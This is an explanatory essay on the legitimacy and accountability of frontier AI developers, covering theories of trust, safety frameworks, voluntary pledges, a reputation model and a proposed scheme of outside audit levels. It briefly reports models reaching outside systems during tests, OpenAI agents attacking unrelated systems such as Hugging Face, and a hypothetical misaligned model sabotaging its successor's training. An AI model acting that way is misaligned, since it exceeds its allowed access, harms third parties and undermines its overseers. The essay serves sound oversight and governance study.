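# Legitimacy and accountability of advanced AI developers: how trust can be earned, checked and regained

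## What trust, legitimacy and accountability mean for AI developers

The legitimacy and accountability of AI developers is a subject within AI governance. It concerns whether outsiders have good reason to rely on the judgement of the companies that build the most capable AI systems about what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Most of its vocabulary comes from older work by moral philosophers on trust, by political theorists on the right to rule, and by scholars of public administration on how officials answer for their conduct.

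The practical difficulty is that outsiders can see little. A company that trains a new model usually picks the tests for dangerous abilities, runs most of them, decides whether the results are acceptable and writes the public account. Outsiders can try the finished product, but they mostly cannot examine the versions the company keeps for its own use, the tests it left out of its account, or the incidents it thought too minor to mention. If the company has misjudged the danger, some of the harm falls on outsiders, including people who never bought anything from it.

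Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company has a board that is meant to hold executives to the company's purposes. External evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are small organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, usually on terms negotiated with the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models but is not a regulator, while the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models.

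### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to rely on them to act as promised without being able to fully check or compel them. Someone is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts them. People misplace both trust and mistrust. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave an example of each. Supposedly shrewd professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

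A general increase in trust is therefore a poor goal. The proper aim is what O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". A company cannot produce trust directly, because other people give or withhold it, but it can behave well and supply evidence that it does. A campaign to increase public trust in AI companies would benefit the public only if the companies deserved that trust, though it might benefit the companies either way.

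Opinion polls are little help in deciding whom to trust, since they measure attitudes towards whole types of people or institutions. In 2007, 90% of Britons told a pollster that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but that doesn't show whether a particular doctor is any good. Direct evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get. O'Neill's explanation is that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false commitment fails at once if others can easily detect it. This matters greatly for AI, where we should expect both honest developers and competent dishonest ones to seem candid and publish well-produced reports.

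O'Neill advises asking narrower questions. People seldom need to judge a whole institution; they need to know whether a particular claim is true or a particular commitment is reliable. A frontier developer might be trustworthy on some matters and not on others. Its skill at building models does not show that its tests would catch a dangerous ability in one. It might report its test results honestly, including the unflattering ones, but its commitments for next year might still be unreliable if a rival pulls ahead.

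The usual three parts of trustworthiness are competence, honesty and reliability. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill added motivation, which philosophers disagree about.

### Self-interest or goodwill

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, based trust on self-interest. Suppose you and another person regularly do things for each other. If you are quite sure that they want the relationship to continue, you can trust them, because they have a selfish reason to look after your interests. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest", because your interests have become part of theirs. It doesn't require affection. The other person could still betray you, but they have a strong reason not to.

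Hardin acknowledged that nobody can have such relationships with vast numbers of people, and that very large stakes strain even the good ones. He asked whom you would sell your house to in return for twenty years of monthly payments that no court would enforce. Where this kind of trust is not enough, people turn to substitutes. A neighbour vouches for a plumber, a professional body certifies a doctor's competence, or a government enforces contracts.

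Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Trust, on her account, is reliance on another person's goodwill, and it leaves the truster open to betrayal. One can rely on people's habits, fears or greed without trusting them. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks, and if he had overslept they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In another of Baier's examples, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not conflict with his profits.

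On Hardin's account, a frontier developer needs a lasting reason to care what happens to the people who rely on it, such as the risk that customers would leave or governments would stop buying. That reason has to outweigh whatever the company could gain by betraying their trust. A large business client can give the company such a reason, but someone who buys nothing from it and only lives in the world its products change has no relationship with it for the company to value. Concern for its reputation may give the company some reason to care about that person. On Baier's account, the developer would have to care about them anyway, even when doing so was expensive, which is when her shopkeeper's reliability becomes doubtful.

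Both accounts have well-known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. This gives him a reason to serve most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew what it was. The objection is that encapsulated interest explains reliability but not trustworthiness. The same problem arises with companies that know more than their customers do, because a firm can keep people content while neglecting an interest they do not know is at stake. Against the goodwill account, we seem able to trust strangers without assuming they feel any goodwill towards us, and a benevolent person may still be someone we should not rely on. Employees can have goodwill, but they may leave, and it is unclear whether a company itself can have any.

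Some writers doubt that trust is the right word for large institutions. Hardin came to argue that government can function without trust. Guido Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, replied that trust in government may be overrated, but that it goes too far to call it impossible or unnecessary. For AI developers, it is probably safer to keep the word and ask each time who is relying on whom, and for what.

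Baier treated trust as entrusting, in which A leaves B in charge of some valued thing C, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kind her motives, because nobody put her in charge of the decor. Similarly, people who trust a developer to sell them a working product have not asked it to decide how much risk their society should run. A developer might be competent, honest, reliable and full of goodwill and still exceed what it was entrusted to do.

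### Legitimacy

That complaint is about legitimacy, the right to exercise power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a charismatic leader or confidence in its legality. In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether the power is justified. John Locke held that political power over people is justified only if they consent to it. A developer with an admired founder could have a good deal of legitimacy in Weber's sense without having the consent Locke required.

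Political theorists developed these ideas for states, which give orders and punish people who disobey. A company that sells software does neither, and property and contract law arguably give it all the right it needs, though some private decisions have effects far beyond the people who agreed to them. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) raised a similar difficulty about governments. When the German central bank set interest rates, it affected the unemployed in France, who had no vote in Germany. If a frontier developer releases a system that makes cyberattacks easier, the victims may be neither its customers nor its shareholders. The case for demanding legitimacy from a developer therefore grows with how far its products' effects reach beyond their buyers.

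Scharpf distinguished two ways of justifying power, drawing on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from the consent of the governed. Binding decisions should express the preferences of those they bind, who then have reason to comply because the rules are in a sense their own. Output legitimacy comes from results. Decisions should serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Either kind of legitimacy can fail on its own. Seeking everyone's consent may block any effective solution, and a majority that gets its way may use its power against a minority.

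A developer that defends its position by pointing to future medicines and careful engineering is making an output argument. This is a respectable argument, and Scharpf himself later said he would give output legitimacy priority, although some colleagues thought that even ranking it equally with input legitimacy falsified the democratic principle. But his account of output legitimacy also includes individual rights, independent courts and other limits on power that stop office holders from serving themselves and their clients. Good results without such limits meet only half of his test. People also want different things, so someone has to decide which results count as good.

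Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the category of "throughput", which covers how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process between input and output is. Much of what developers now offer the public falls into this category. A company that publishes its policies and invites comments has improved its process, but it has given the public a share in the decision only if the comments can change it.

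### Accountability

The word "accountability" goes back to royal record-keeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders give a count of what they possessed, which his agents recorded in the Domesday Books. Today the public demands accountability from the powerful, and people often use the word as loose praise for any institution that seems open and fair. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) argues that this loose use has made the word nearly useless for analysis, and proposes a narrower definition with parts that one can check.

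Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to a specific forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. This obligation may be formal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The actor first explains and justifies its conduct to the forum. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was right. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, ranging from fines to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure that parliament then acts on. Bovens argued that the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information.

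Suppose a developer tests a new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, concludes that the risk is acceptable and publishes a long safety report that nobody can question. The developer is an actor that has explained its conduct, but only to the world at large, so no one in particular is entitled to ask why it dropped a certain test or what the discarded drafts contained. Readers can judge its conduct, but only from the facts it selected. Critical press coverage may hurt the company, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but a reporter whose questions go unanswered can do little more than review the report. By his definition, the report is a form of transparency, which gives a forum information but cannot replace the forum itself.

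Fairly small changes would alter the verdict. An outside evaluator who could see the underlying results and ask questions the company had to answer would count as a forum, and there would be consequences if a regulator or an independent board acted on the evaluator's findings. The case is less clear when the company invited the evaluator and can dismiss them. Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations, but he also says that the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that can cancel the arrangement after an unwelcome question comes close to having that freedom.

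Accountability in this sense is also limited by its timing, because it examines conduct afterwards rather than consulting people beforehand. Bovens notes that expecting hard questions later can make an actor more careful now. Much depends on that deterrent effect where a mistake could do irreversible harm.

More reporting is not always better. O'Neill argues that accountability should reward trustworthy conduct and penalise untrustworthy conduct, and should also give non-experts evidence they can use. She thinks many systems do neither well. Medical consent forms protect doctors from liability while telling patients little they can follow, and exam targets have distorted the teaching they were supposed to measure. She observed that polls generally showed trust in institutions falling over two or three decades in which they faced ever stricter accountability. This does not prove that stricter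 accountability reduced trust, and she grants that malpractice and incompetence explain some of the distrust, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer safety report is a better one.

Checking cannot remove the need for trust altogether. The more we monitor and constrain people, the less we are trusting them, but we then have to trust whoever does the monitoring. O'Neill said in her Reith Lectures that elaborate measures against betrayal ultimately rest on trust, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

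### Five views

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what would justify relying on frontier developers. Some think developers can earn trust as anyone else does, by making public promises and keeping them, especially when doing so is against their interests. A more demanding view is that outsiders with access to non-public information must check what developers say, much as Hardin's certifiers vouch for people we cannot judge ourselves. Others worry more about future temptations than current conduct, and want charters, ownership arrangements and contracts that a company's leaders cannot easily change. Supporters of public authority object that even an honest, well-audited and firmly bound company has no right to make these decisions for everyone else unless law and democratic institutions grant it that right.

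The remaining view is that nobody, whether a company or a state, should hold this power on trust. This view is old. Hardin argues in *Liberal distrust* (2002) that political and economic liberalism began in distrust. In the introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), Karen Cook, Margaret Levi and Hardin also defend institutions that build in distrust of government, but they warn that distrust can cause cooperation in general to break down if it spreads too far.

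Some of this disagreement is about values, which evidence about companies can't resolve, but much of it is about facts. If developers have dropped their promises whenever keeping them became expensive, the case for relying on promises is weak. The case for outside checking depends on whether evaluators and employees can find out what matters and are free to say it. The case for binding rules depends on whether charters and boards have constrained developers when large sums were at stake. The five camps also disagree about how well a good record predicts what a developer will do when a choice is harder, how anyone could measure whether trust is well placed, and what a developer would have to do after a serious failure before it made sense to rely on it again.

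## The view that developers earn trust by making promises and keeping them

The most familiar way for a company to earn trust is to announce what it will do and then do it, especially when that costs money. People who want AI developers to earn trust this way think that public promises give everyone else a standard to hold a company to, and that for now this works better than law. They need not think that the companies are unusually virtuous.

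### The case for voluntary commitment

Developers know their models better than anyone else. Their staff work with a new model before outsiders see it, and know which tests it failed and which safeguards it got around. A legislator who wanted to set a sensible limit would have to start by asking the developers.

Companies can also act faster than lawmakers. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. A company can rewrite its safety policy in weeks, though it can weaken the policy just as quickly.

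The third argument is that developers can lead by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this the "Race to the Top". By this he means that a company that adopts a responsible practice shows that the practice is possible, and market-like forces then push its rivals to copy it. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Published safety techniques are free for others to use, and published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

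Amodei's best example is from hiring. Many candidates joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates gave this reason. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that rivals can copy without giving up too much.

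The spread of safety frameworks fits the argument fairly well. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. British ministers deserve some of the credit, because they had asked companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the approach and says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Only its behaviour when such sacrifices are required can settle that claim. He also thinks that promises are not enough, and the same essay proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development.

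Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has more confidence in the market. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports his view that market forces can manage the risks and that companies should pause whenever they feel they are not in control. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a meeting in Scotland the same week, where he compared AI to a car or an aircraft engine that needs proper testing before release. Medicine and transport already have their own rules, and he would add new laws only where a particular use of AI goes wrong. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026), he thinks companies that cannot control their systems should close. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has a large stake in their continuing to build. That doesn't make his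 analogy wrong, but it fits a product on sale better than a model that causes harm while its maker is still testing it.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, puts more weight on the courts. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks answered that their companies were the frontier and could simply agree to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he saw no need to suspend competition law for them or to set up an approval process in place of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. He also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and told CBS News that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). His approach doesn't rely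 only on voluntary action, because product liability legally constrains developers.

Competition law makes it difficult for companies to make promises together. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety standards without breaking the law. Ingham reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, told The Times that the plan was "a cartel by any other name". A joint promise to delay a dangerous model and a joint promise to keep out competitors can look similar from outside, and one agreement could do both.

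### How a safety framework works

A safety framework turns a general promise to be careful into a procedure. The company first sets capability thresholds, the points at which an ability would make a model dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training to make a known biological threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework also covers harmful manipulation, meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

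The company then tests the model, for example by giving it expert questions or checking whether novices who use it do better at a dangerous task than novices who don't. Because models keep improving between tests, Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Results are often unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

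A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from thieves who could run a stolen copy without restrictions. Others, such as filters that block answers about making weapons, limit what users can get out of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind reviews a "safety case", a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before public release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

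Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils, and Anthropic has an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for its policy. At all three companies, the people who decide work for the company seeking to release the product.

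As a last step, developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its test results and safeguards. Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its models together, and it sends some of these reports to outside reviewers.

The frameworks differ most in how firmly they bind the developer when rivals are less careful. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to a delay only if it believes it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly and judge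 that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry, since they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

These escape clauses can reasonably be defended. If a reckless rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a careful company that holds back may lose influence and protect nobody. A promise with an openly stated exception is also easier to believe than an absolute one that everybody expects the company to drop. But the exceptions apply when competition is fiercest, which is when outsiders most need the promise.

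### Public pledges from 2023 to 2026

Developers have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to test models internally and externally before release, protect model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

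The pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was more specific. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. That last promise is probably the most demanding one that developers have made together, although each company chose its own threshold.

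Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

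### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Paris Call came six weeks after an American agreement with different members. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests.

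The text is about a page long and carries the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its premise is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
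2. An internal team with real authority checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

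The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a closing passage in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that he compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Accord creates no new legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for breaking it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei told reporters it was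 only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Ten days later, ABC News's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) described investors and founders in San Francisco as delighted with the government's hands-off approach.

The Accord improves on the earlier pledges by covering training as well as release and by giving the external auditor a body to report to. A board committee could count as a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question executives and the board can dismiss them. But the public, whose confidence the signatories say they want, has no right to see what the committee sees. And unlike the Seoul pledge, none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company would stop. A company could in principle comply fully with the Accord, learn from its auditor that a control had failed, and decide for itself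 what counted as fixing it.

### When keeping a promise pays

A promise without legal penalties can still bind a company that would lose something by breaking it. Economists usually explain this with a model of reputation that quantifies Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest. Suppose a good name is worth r to a company each year, in extra sales, better recruits and friendlier governments. Money next year is worth less than money now, so the company multiplies next year's benefit by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which makes it worth δr today. The following year's benefit is worth δ²r, and so on. The total over all future years is δr/(1−δ).

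Now suppose that breaking a promise would bring a one-time gain of G. With probability p others find out, and the company loses its good name for good. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

p × δr/(1−δ) ≥ G.

With r = 1 and δ = 0.9, the good name is worth 9. If discovery is certain, the company will keep any promise if breaking it would gain less than 9. If the probability of discovery, p, is only one half, the expected loss falls to 4.5, and the company can no longer be relied on to keep a promise when breaking it would gain 6. The calculation favors the mechanism because it assumes that broken promises are discovered immediately and never forgiven.

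Reputation won't hold a company back if G is very large. If the first company to automate its own research would gain 100, with p at one half and δ at 0.9, a good name would have to be worth about 22 a year, rather than 1, to hold the company back. A short expected future has a similar effect, since δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next year in which reputation matters. If the company thinks each year has an even chance of settling the race for good, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the value of its good name drops from 9 to about 0.8.

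Some executives at frontier developers expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. If they are right, a developer could gain a lot by breaking a promise and would have little time to benefit from a good reputation, so reputation would be least effective at making it keep its word. The inequality also omits harm to other people, which affects the company's decision only if it leads to lost business, lawsuits or regulation.

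Defenders can reply that r is larger than sales figures show. Amodei's hiring story suggests that a developer that breaks its word may lose researchers it cannot replace. The Accord's mention of future laws also suggests a larger r, since companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason to make self-policing succeed. That reason weakens if they doubt the government would act, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

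Huang and Sacks can answer that G is smaller than it looks, because an unsafe product may fail in the market and a company that has to pay for the damage gains less by rushing. Such liability is growing in Europe, where Constantin notes that strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove carelessness, extends to standalone software from 9 December 2026. This is a good answer for ordinary accidents, but it is weaker for a catastrophe, because no court can collect more than a company owns. It is weaker still if the company gains by using a model internally to get ahead, because then there is no customer to sue.

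Another reply is that the people who run these companies care about more than money. Some may keep a promise because they made it, or because they fear what their technology could do. Calling a promise "morally binding" makes sense only on that assumption, which is plausible, since people do keep promises that go against their interests. But outsiders cannot observe such motives directly, and a company's next chief executive may not share them.

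That leaves p, which companies can raise by making promises precise enough that others can see when they are broken. If a developer says it will test every model for a named ability before release and publish the result, an employee or a reporter can notice when it doesn't. It is hard to catch a company failing to be "robust" or to invite outside testers "where appropriate". Even a precise promise does little if all the evidence stays inside the company. In the example above, the promise worth 6 to break becomes safe once the chance of discovery reaches two thirds, even if the company's character does not improve.

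## The view that developers' claims must be checked by outsiders

Broken promises are easier to discover if independent experts can see the evidence inside a company and report on it. The argument for such checks applies equally to honest companies, because without outside checks nobody can tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

### Why a company's own evidence is not enough

Suppose that a safe model passes any given safety test with probability 0.95, that an unsafe one passes with probability 0.5, and that the results are independent. A developer runs ten tests and publishes only three passes. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least three of the ten, but an unsafe one will too about 95% of the time. A reader who started out thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is safe at 51%, so the report is almost no evidence of safety.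 If an outsider picks three tests instead, a safe model passes them all 86% of the time and an unsafe one only 12.5%. Three passes should then lead the same reader to put the chance that the model is safe at 87%.

The developer that published its own three passes may have been honest, but readers would still be right to discount its report, because a dishonest developer with an unsafe model could have published the same one. Publishing all ten results would help only if readers could be sure that there was no eleventh. Evidence that a company selects itself therefore cannot show that the company is trustworthy, so an honest company has a selfish reason to let someone else select the evidence.

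### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) was an early and influential statement of this argument. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and his co-authors came from universities, research institutes and other companies. Many developers had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the developers followed them. The report called on developers to make verifiable claims, which are specific enough for evidence to count for or against them, such as "we tested this model before our staff used it".

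The report grouped its proposals into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives. For example, a developer could offer bounties for safety flaws, as software companies already do for security bugs, to give outsiders a reason to look for what its own staff had missed. Software mechanisms make a system easier to inspect. One example is an audit trail, a log of how a company built, tested and ran a system, which investigators can use to reconstruct what went wrong. Hardware mechanisms concern the physical computers. If a company measured precisely how much computing power each project used, an outsider could compare the total with its machines' capacity and ask about any large gap.

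Third-party audits were also on the institutional list. They have since become the centre of the approach, because outsiders can make little use of logs and measurements they cannot see.

### What an audit would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan so far in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against its published policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would have more to do if companies took this advice.

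The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of the model or the data around it, and harm to users through their relationship with it, such as emotional dependence. The plan leaves out broader effects such as unemployment and the gradual loss of human skills, which are hard to trace to one company's actions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error. A company's main product might be well controlled, for example, while an internal research model has fewer safeguards and more permissions. A new tool or a looser filter can also make the same model more dangerous after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but causes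 harm through a long chain of automated steps. A company can also secure its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed to theft.

Auditors would need access to much more than a finished model. They would test versions with the safeguards switched off, to see what the model could do if those safeguards failed. They would also read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, find out how the company had used its computing power, and interview staff. Much of this information is commercially valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands, so they would often work inside a secure environment that the company provides. Brundage and colleagues add that the environment should stop the company from watching the tests, since the company could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

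### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can be described in the same words but justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how deep an audit went. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

| Level | Access and methods | A conclusion it could support | What it leaves open |
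|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months of tests on one system from the outside, with some internal documents | The auditor found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work with test logs, decision records, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
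| AAL-3 (high) | Several years of monitoring, with full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware, and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by independent teams, with surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering and tests of the chips | The company obeyed an agreed restriction even if it was trying to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

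In January 2026, the best existing assessments reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment in the methods. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, rising to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Training a frontier model costs far more, so secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably greater obstacles than price.

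Suppose a developer says it tested a new model before its staff began using it. An auditor working at AAL-1 could run its own tests on the model, but would mostly have to take the company's word for the dates. At AAL-2, it could compare the test logs with records of when employees first got access, repeat some of the tests, and ask engineers when they started using the model. This would probably expose a careless company, but it could still miss a research team that had spent weeks using the model on a system the auditor never sampled.

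An auditor at AAL-3 would already be monitoring the company when the model first ran, so it would not have to reconstruct the order of events. It would also have an account of the company's computing power, so the company would find it difficult to hide heavy use of an untested model. AAL-4 is for a company that might be trying to deceive its auditors. It relies on records that the company cannot alter unnoticed and on several audit teams that do not depend on each other.

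Even an AAL-4 audit would confirm only that the testing came first. To find out whether the tests were any good, auditors have to choose their own measures, and Brundage and colleagues think they should be free to do so at any level. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date. If the company gives the model new tools a week later, the tests no longer cover the system its staff use. Under the proposal, each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they stop holding.

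### Models that never leave the company

Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and testing the finished model does not reveal those procedures.

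Apollo's main example is an incident in 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The incident shows that a model can cause harm outside a company before the company releases it, though one incident can't establish how common such cases are.

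For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR assess the risks from AI agents that their own staff were using. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these summaries are weaker evidence because each company chooses what to include.

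A useful disclosure about internal use would cover which unreleased models staff rely on, since when, what those models can do without a person's approval, how much of this activity the company monitors, and what the monitoring has caught. Developers can fairly object to publishing all of this, because an unreleased model's abilities are a trade secret and the gaps in its monitoring would interest attackers. They could therefore show the details to auditors and publish the auditors' conclusions, but they would still have little reason to conceal that such models are in use.

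### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities together, and thought the evaluators would let them verify each other's promises to do so. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever other companies did.

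Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Resident examiners learn how a bank operates because they are there all year, and an embedded evaluator could learn about a developer in the same way. But by law, a bank cannot turn examiners away or deny them its records, and their agency can order it to change its practices. An embedded evaluator is there by invitation and has no such authority. The evaluator may be more useful to the public in one respect, since bank examiners usually have to keep their findings confidential.

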